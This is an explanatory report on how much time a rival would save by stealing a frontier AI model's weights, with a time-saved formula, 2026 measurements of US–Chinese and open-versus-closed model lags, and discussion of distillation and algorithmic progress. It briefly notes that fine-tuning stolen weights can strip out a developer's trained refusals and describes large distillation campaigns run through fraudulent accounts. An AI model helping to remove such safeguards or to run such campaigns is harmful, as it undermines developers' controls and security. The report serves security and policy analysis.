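# How much of a lead in AI the theft of a frontier model's weights would erase

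## Model weights, leads and what it means to save time

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called *weights*. Its developer starts with a network of simple arithmetic operations whose settings are more or less random, runs a vast amount of text and other data through it, and has computers repeatedly make small adjustments to the settings to improve the network's predictions. The weights are the settings that remain when training ends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, defines them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights and the code that runs them together make up the model. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached so far.

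A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, as with any other data. A rival who obtains the weights has the same model as the company that trained it, without having done the training, so a theft could erase part of the top developer's lead over its competitors. How much it would erase depends on what the thief would have achieved without the theft, which makes it hard to estimate.

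### What the file contains and what it leaves out

When training ends, the weights are in what amounts to a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. An ordinary external hard drive holds a few terabytes.

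The file is valuable because it is expensive to produce. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as combining all the costly ingredients of a model. These include computing power, training data and improvements in method that make training efficient. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year) at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Anyone trying to reproduce the weights needs all of these ingredients. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

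Running a finished model takes far less than producing one. RAND lists only two requirements, *inference compute* and the model's architecture. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is the layout of the network before training starts, and a thief might work that out from the structure of the weights. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, added some skill in machine learning to the list and called all of these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is true for getting answers out of a stolen model, but less true for a company or state that wants millions of people or thousands of automated researchers to use it at once, because the total cost of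 inference grows with use.

Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek publish *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that these releases generally come without the training code or the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can run it, study it and train it a little further for a particular purpose (*fine-tuning*), but cannot repeat the run that produced it. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position, but with a more capable model. The thief would also escape the developer's controls. Nevo notes that monitoring customers' requests no longer helps once someone else runs the model, and that fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

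Stealing the weights would give the thief the model, but not the training data, the *algorithmic insights* (the techniques and know-how that went into building the model), the staff who remember which attempts failed, or the developer's chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says a thief can replicate a model's capabilities, "bypassing the underlying research entirely". That is right for the stolen model, but the thief would need that research to build the next one.

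Some of the missing pieces can leak in other ways. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and RAND observes that an engineer can leave with it memorized. More people also need to know it for their jobs. Nevo lists the code base, particular algorithmic insights and the training data as worth protecting in their own right. A thief who also got those would be better placed to build a successor, so an estimate for "a theft" has to specify what the thief took. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates here assume the thief took only the weights and the code needed to run them.

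Weight theft also differs from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Unlike a thief, the developer doesn't have the stronger model's weights and must still train a model to imitate it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation on a large scale.

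### Counting the months

Three quantities are enough for a first answer.

The follower's *lag*, which is also the leader's lead, is the number of months between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. Measuring the gap in time has an advantage over measuring it in test scores, because a ten-point difference on a test may represent a month of work or a year.

The *absorption time* runs from when the thief gets the weights to when it is using the model for real work at a useful scale. During those months, the thief gets little benefit from the weights.

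The *time saved* is how much earlier the thief has a working model of a given capability than it would have had without the theft. Write *R* for the number of months, counted from the day of the theft, that the thief would have needed to reach an equal model anyway, and *A* for the absorption time. Then:

time saved = *R* − *A*, or zero if *A* is larger than *R*

In a hypothetical case, a follower is seven months behind the leader and steals the leader's best model on the day training ends. The follower needs two months to get the model working. Without the theft, it would have had an equal model after seven months, so the theft saves it five months.

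*R* equals the lag only because the theft happened on the first day. If the same follower stole the same model three months later, its own programme would be only four months from an equal model. The stolen model would take two months to set up, so the theft would save two months. If the follower waited until month six, its own model would be only a month away and the theft would save no time, though the follower might still learn something from the weights.

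Other things being equal, then, the newest model is the most valuable to steal. It may well be an *internal model*, one that its developer uses but has not released. *Certified Safe* points out that thieves can also take a model that its developer has trained but not yet put into use. Estimates that start from public models may therefore understate what a thief could gain. The public lag measures how long followers take to match what the leader has released, and the leader may have had the capability for some time before releasing it.

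In this simple form, the formula also means that a theft cannot save more time than the thief was behind. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief could gain "years of advantage" over its position without the theft, and *AI Security Priorities* also puts the gain at potentially years. For the subtraction to give a saving of two years, the thief must be more than two years behind. That could describe a country with no serious AI developer of its own, although such a country is also likely to be short of the chips and engineers that keep absorption time down. It does not describe the nearest followers, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that even the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A close follower could save years only through something the formula leaves out.

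*R* is harder to estimate than absorption time. People who have set up large models can give informed estimates of absorption time, but *R* is the time the follower would have needed without the theft, which no one can observe once the theft has happened. A follower that would have needed seven months at its old pace might have hired well and taken five, or lost access to chips and taken twelve. The measured lag is the best available proxy for *R*, but it doesn't account for such changes.

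### Why time saved is not the gap that remains

A stolen model stays as good as the leader's model was on the day of the theft, while the leader goes on to train the next one. It is therefore wrong to conclude that a follower who was seven months behind and saved five months is now two months behind for good.

In the same invented case, the leader keeps its old pace, the follower's own programme continues exactly as before, and the follower does nothing with the stolen model except use it. The gap at any point is how long ago the leader first reached the level that the follower can match.

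| Months after the theft | Gap without the theft (months) | Gap with the theft (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |

In month two the follower starts using the stolen model and goes from seven months behind to two. It then falls another month behind every month. In month seven its own programme produces a model as good as the stolen one, and from that point the theft makes no difference to the race. The theft saves the follower five months, because it has a model of that standard in month two instead of month seven. But the gap is smaller only during those five months, and it is as small as two months only when the follower first starts using the stolen model.

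How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models limits the value of a stolen one. Nevo accepted that it is relevant to competition between countries over who has the most capable models, but was more concerned about misuse, where the comparison with the leader hardly matters. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so a few months later when its developer has a better one. For a military or intelligence service, too, five months with a capability it would otherwise have lacked could be worth a great deal even if the gap then reopens. Time saved measures how long a thief has such a capability early, but not how much they could do with it.

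The table rests on assumptions that would not hold in real cases, and three departures matter most. The first is computing power. A follower with too few chips may get the stolen model working in two months but run it at a fraction of the leader's scale, so the real gap in month two would be larger than the table shows. The second is the *research speed-up*, the factor by which using AI raises a developer's rate of algorithmic progress. If the stolen model makes the follower's own researchers faster, the gap need not return to seven months. This is the most likely way for a close follower to gain more than the formula allows, although the leader has the same model and had it first. The third is repeated access. If a thief can also copy each successor model, the gap never has time to reopen fully.

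### The public record

A real case would make all of this easier to settle, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since.

RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time escaped irreversibly. It cited press accounts of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither case helps much in estimating how much of a lead a theft would erase. According to Nevo, Meta was already giving the LLaMA weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. If so, a rival could have saved little time by stealing them.

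The incidents reported in 2026 came closer to a theft of model weights but did not amount to one. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the then restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They did not reach its weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own disclosures. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached private code at OpenAI during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that job applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

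The absence of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta's summary of a Financial Times report from December 2026, says that security assessments place both companies at or below the third level of RAND's five-level scale, which is short of what would stop a capable state. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic places state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its current protections and believes that no frontier developer can keep them out. A victim might not notice a theft, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reason to keep quiet about it. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attributed to a group working for Russian foreign intelligence, the intruders spent about fourteen months inside government and company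 networks before anyone caught them, by the estimate that Nevo cites, and the public still does not know exactly what they copied.

Nobody outside the organisations involved has timed how long a rival takes to make use of a stolen frontier model, either because no such theft has happened or because any thefts have stayed secret. Every estimate of the time such a theft would save, including those from people with long experience in security, is therefore inferred from other evidence, such as the measured lag between developers, the time engineers take to set up a model they obtained legally, or the record of espionage in older technologies.

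## How far ahead the leading developers are in 2026

Several groups measure how far followers trail the leader. This gap is the best guide to *R*, the time a follower would have needed to match the stolen model without the theft. The groups' 2026 estimates for the closest followers range from about two months to about ten. The gap did change during the year, but much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

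Most of these figures compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons largely overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

### Turning test scores into months

An analyst measures a follower's lag by taking its best score today and counting the months since the leader first reached that score.

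The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient scale for measuring the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it by combining results from many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one score per model. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 the previous August, and the first leading model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Moonshot was therefore five months behind when it released Kimi K2.6. By the end of May the same model was more than six months behind. A lag measured in the week of a follower's big release is about as small as it will get until the follower's next one.

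Another way is to start from the gap in points. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, or 7.8 points more. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the gap is worth:

7.8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.7 months

This is longer than five months because the two methods measure different things. The first gives the time since the leader passed Kimi K2.6's level, while the second estimates how long the follower would need, at the leader's average pace, to reach the level of the leader's newest model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, similarly distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. *R* is forward-looking, but analysts can measure only the backward-looking gap because the follower has not caught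 up.

The two gaps differ when the follower's pace changes. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A day later, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could produce a lag of up to nine months. That figure is not a measurement of the lag in November. If the warning proves right, a model stolen in late 2026 would have a larger *R* than the measured lag suggests.

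### What the measurements found

Epoch AI has made the longest series of comparisons. To compare countries, it took the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and found the last date when the best American model scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. It compared open-weight with closed models in an October 2025 study and again in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its narrower findings, including those on cybersecurity and on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

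Two government bodies also publish results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026) and a model from another Chinese developer in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model with the same score as each leading open-weight model.

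| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, Epoch index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, Epoch index | 3 on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, Epoch index | 4 on average |
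| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cybersecurity | about 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

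The 14-month maximum dates back to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Epoch's four-month figure for May 2026 depends on a lenient rule. Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results at random and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. This favors the follower because the scores are very uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score. When Epoch required the follower's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is close to the lag implied by the average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The gap was around 7 points in October 2025, so the apparent growth in the lag from three months to four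 reflects a change of only about one point on the index.

CAISI borrows its method from exam scoring. It treats models as students and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, choosing the values that best fit the results under this rule:

probability that the model solves the question = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. In the May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times better. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI didn't give a lag for GLM-5.2, so the table shows the time between its release and the releases of the American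 models CAISI named as closest. These were GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, for overall ability, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for cybersecurity.

In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer estimate for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, putting China 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and a follower may lag further in these capabilities than it does on average.

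### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in spring 2026 ranged from about two months to eight. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier. CAISI put the lag at eight months. The estimates differed less for GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about six on CAISI's tests.

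The individual results explain most of the difference. On CAISI's three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which is too close to full marks to show how far apart the models are. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%.

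*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by eight to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by four to six months on the public ones. The analysis suggests that developers are failing to filter public test questions out of their training data, tuning their models to do well on the tests, or both. The conflicting results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into its training data.

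Private tests can err in the other direction, by overstating the lead. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some private benchmarks have also been partly exposed to the closed developers, which could inflate the leaders' scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on a science benchmark. It still found an eight-month lag, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

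User-preference leaderboards, where people see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, show the smallest gaps. The Stanford AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, found that the gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed on one of them. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, it ranked above Opus 4.8 for text on Arena's leaderboard and above both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimates that the release cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

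A week after the release, the two governments' testers published results on harder tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers did not estimate the lag in months and called the results preliminary, but the gap is much wider than the one on Arena. This is most likely because most people's questions are not very hard, and when two models both answer well, votes reflect style as much as ability.

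Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader's score was rising. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of around 3% by October.

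The lag on real work matters most in a theft, because the thief wants the model for what it can do. Private tests come closest to measuring that lag, though *How far behind are open models* suggests that even these may understate it, because closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from actual use, and benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. The same analysis found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2's 3.4-month lag on the index would become a little over six months on private tests, close to what CAISI found and to Epoch's October figure for cybersecurity. Around six months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the nearest Chinese follower at the end of 2026, with three and nine months as plausible bounds.

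That figure reflects whatever help China's developers already get from abroad. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, distillation and espionage among the sources of Chinese capability, so past spying may already have shortened the measured lag.

### American rivals

The thief could also be another American company, or someone selling to one. The gaps among the top US developers are much smaller. In Epoch's scores from May 2026, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times from November 2025 to March 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155.1, a level Anthropic had reached with Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored 156.2, which Google had passed about two months earlier. The uncertainty on each score is several points wide, so even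 the order of these companies is unclear.

Other American developers may be further behind. If one of them trailed by six months, stealing the weights could save it as much time as a Chinese company would save.

### Models that have not been released

All these lags are measured from the day the leader released its model, but a thief might steal it earlier. Epoch warns that its comparison may understate the true gap because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and Epoch can score a model only if enough public results exist.

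Companies rarely disclose when they start using a model internally, so only a few cases show how long they hold models back. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model in March 2023. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, nearly four months after announcing it on 20 December 2024, though it may have kept improving the model in between. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in restricted use by April 2026, but its public flagship remained Opus 4.8 until June, when it released Fable 5.

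In CAISI's tests, the restricted model Mythos Preview scored 57% on the browser-exploitation benchmark, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, and 38% for Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on another hacking benchmark and almost as well on PortBench.

The delay between training a model and releasing it may have shortened since GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between December 2025 and April 2026, four to eight weeks apart, and a company that releases so often has less reason to hold each model back that long. It could still be keeping a larger model in reserve. A delay of two to four months is a fair guess for an ordinary release, and some models may never be released.

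The follower may hold models back too, which reduces the effect. Suppose the public lag is *L* months, the leader keeps a finished model for *h* months before releasing it, and the follower keeps its own equal model for *g* months. If the thief takes the leader's model on the day training ends, then:

*R* = *L* + *h* − *g*

If the public lag is six months, and the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, *R* is eight months. For a Chinese developer that publishes its weights soon after training, *g* is probably small, so *R* includes most of the leader's hidden lead. A leading American rival also tests and uses its models before it releases them, so *h* and *g* roughly cancel and *R* stays near two months. If such a rival also needed two months to get the stolen model working, as in the earlier example, the theft would save it no time.

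## How followers catch up without stealing anything

*R*, the time a follower would need to match a stolen model on its own, depends on how well the follower can copy the leader without theft. Followers have been good at this, and the nearest Chinese developers trail by about six months despite having far less to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

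Catching up costs less than leading. In a model from the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge lower the cost of reproducing a capability after a developer first demonstrates it. As that cost falls, more and more actors find the capability worth acquiring, even if governments change nothing. Export controls and similar barriers delay this spread for a limited time.

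### Copying what the leader shows

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower can learn is that an approach works. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on GPT-3 and eight similar models, found that Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build one. They had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with scale. After seeing GPT-3, DeepMind took seven months to produce a better model, Gopher. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

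DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. Based on public release dates, DeepMind appeared to be 19 months behind OpenAI, but the real gap was seven months.

Followers with fewer resources took much longer. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came out 23 months after the original and was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. Its final training run cost roughly $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because Meta had newer chips. The main obstacle for GPT-3's imitators was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of skilled staff.

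Published details helped less than the news that GPT-3 worked. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, saved about a month by reusing the training settings that OpenAI had published. The lack of open training code delayed the collective by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Later projects had less code to write because Nvidia had released its Megatron-LM training software. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* lists OPT-175B and three other GPT-3 successors among the models whose developers built on that software.

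The leaders have since become more secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, pointed out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Employees can easily take these secrets with them. Toner (2026), who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the secrets often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one.

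Staff moves and open publication narrow the gap only if followers gain more from them than leaders do, and Epoch AI doubts that followers gain much more. Researchers also move from poorer developers to richer ones, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders can copy the models and methods that Chinese companies publish, too.

### Rebuilding from hints

When a leader keeps its method secret, followers have to work it out from what the leader does disclose. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in November 2020, and DeepMind described the system to the other competitors only in outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, took five design features from that outline and tried different ways of combining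 them. Their system, RoseTTAFold, was running in a public test by mid-May 2021, less than six months after the outline, and they published it in July. It beat every other system in that test but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the competition's proteins, it scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, by Epoch AI's reading of the published charts.

DeepMind published its full method on the same day that RoseTTAFold was published. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that another group still needed until November 2022 to release OpenFold, an open model about as capable as AlphaFold 2. The hints had been enough to get an academic team most of the way in half a year, but closing the remaining gap was slow even with a full description of the method.

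DeepSeek took less time to follow o1, OpenAI's first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek started with V3, a model it had already trained. An experimental version, R1-Zero, tried each problem 16 times, and software checked the answers and gave each attempt a reward. Training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. R1-Zero's average score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added more training stages to make the finished R1 more readable and more useful outside mathematics and programming.

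In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and roughly matched it on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, but did worse on Aider, another programming test. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that R1 also did worse than o1 in a game about discovering new elements by combining old ones. The true lag was probably longer than four months, because OpenAI is likely to have finished o1 some time before announcing it. R1 may not be a pure case of reconstruction, because a US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Mahmood's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026).

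Among the 2026 cases, Kimi K3 came closest to catching up. In July it scored 158 on Epoch's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. That was within a point and a half of GPT-5.5 Pro, then three months old, but Kimi K3 was much weaker at the hardest hacking tasks.

| Leader's model | Follower's model | Months | What the follower matched | Where it fell short |
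|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | 7 | Better on a wide range of tests | No clear shortfall |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 | Roughly equal overall | About 2% less accurate |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 7 | Most of the accuracy | About 10 points lower |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 24 | Similar accuracy | No clear shortfall |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Mathematics, some programming | Other programming, exploration |
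| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | Overall ability in US government tests | Behind newer US models |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K3 | 3 | Nearly equal on Epoch's index | Hardest hacking tasks |

Strong followers took three to seven months in these cases, and the two slowest reproductions took about two years. Training accounts for part of the delay, because even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to start a new training run. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for such a run. The follower would usually need to run experiments first, while a thief with the weights skips both the experiments and the training.

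### What distillation adds

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model without knowing how its developer built it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four ways to use a stronger model's outputs. The follower can train on the stronger model's answers or step-by-step reasoning, use it to clean up other training data, or have it grade the new model's attempts at hard problems. These methods can speed up or replace some phases of development, as Toner told the Senate committee.

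The campaigns are large. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October Anthropic had attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to Chinese firms, according to SCSP, including 28.8 million by operators linked to Alibaba over about six weeks. CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens of text. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of R1's training.

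It is harder to say how much this helps. Epoch AI examined DeepSeek's use of R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a set of mathematics problems, distillation gave the same performance with several orders of magnitude less training compute than usual. On graduate-level science questions, it reduced the compute only severalfold. The smaller models also lost ability unevenly. The smallest solved 84% of the mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, but answered only 34% of the science questions, compared with R1's 72%.

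A follower that wants a generally capable model will therefore probably gain less from distillation than the best single result suggests. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by "several times" but doesn't close it. Reasoning models still need large-scale trial-and-error training of their own, and distilled models may do better on popular tests than on real work.

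CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise invest so much in it. Their investment is good evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show how many months they gain. To measure the gain, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the companies has the data to do this. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers.

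### The falling cost of an old capability

Even a follower that could not distil or hire anyone from the leader would catch up with today's model eventually, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. If a model takes an amount *C* to train today, then after *t* months an equal model takes:

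*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

The compute needed to match a given model falls to half the original amount after eight months, 35% after a year and an eighth after two years. The compute a thief saves by stealing that model shrinks at the same rate.

The thief's own resources determine how long it would take to match the model without stealing it. If the thief has 1/*k* of the computing power that the leader used, and that amount never grows, better algorithms alone will close the gap after 8 × log₂ *k* months.

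Newer estimates imply a shorter wait. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, or halving every 3.6 months, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. One way of combining the results gave a sixtyfold fall each year, or halving every two months, and another gave sixteenfold. These estimates cover the later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues left out.

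| Thief's computing power, compared with what the leader used | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 3.6 months | Halving every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| One tenth | 27 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months | 24 months | 13 months |

The bottom row is the case where a theft could save years, as Nevo suggested. A thief with a hundredth of the leader's computing power might otherwise wait one to four years for an equal model, though the thief would also be short of chips to run a stolen one. The wait could be longer, because the largest training runs have gained the most from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the innovations it tested together produced only about an eightfold gain at very small scales.

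Epoch acknowledges that the estimates vary widely because the data is poor. It also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Some of the fall in cost may therefore be due to distillation.

The leader stays ahead as costs fall because it can use the improvements that lower costs to train a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*, which raises what each developer can achieve with the same budget. They separate it from an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach an old capability and so reduces the value of a stolen model over time.

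### Does a steady lag prove copying?

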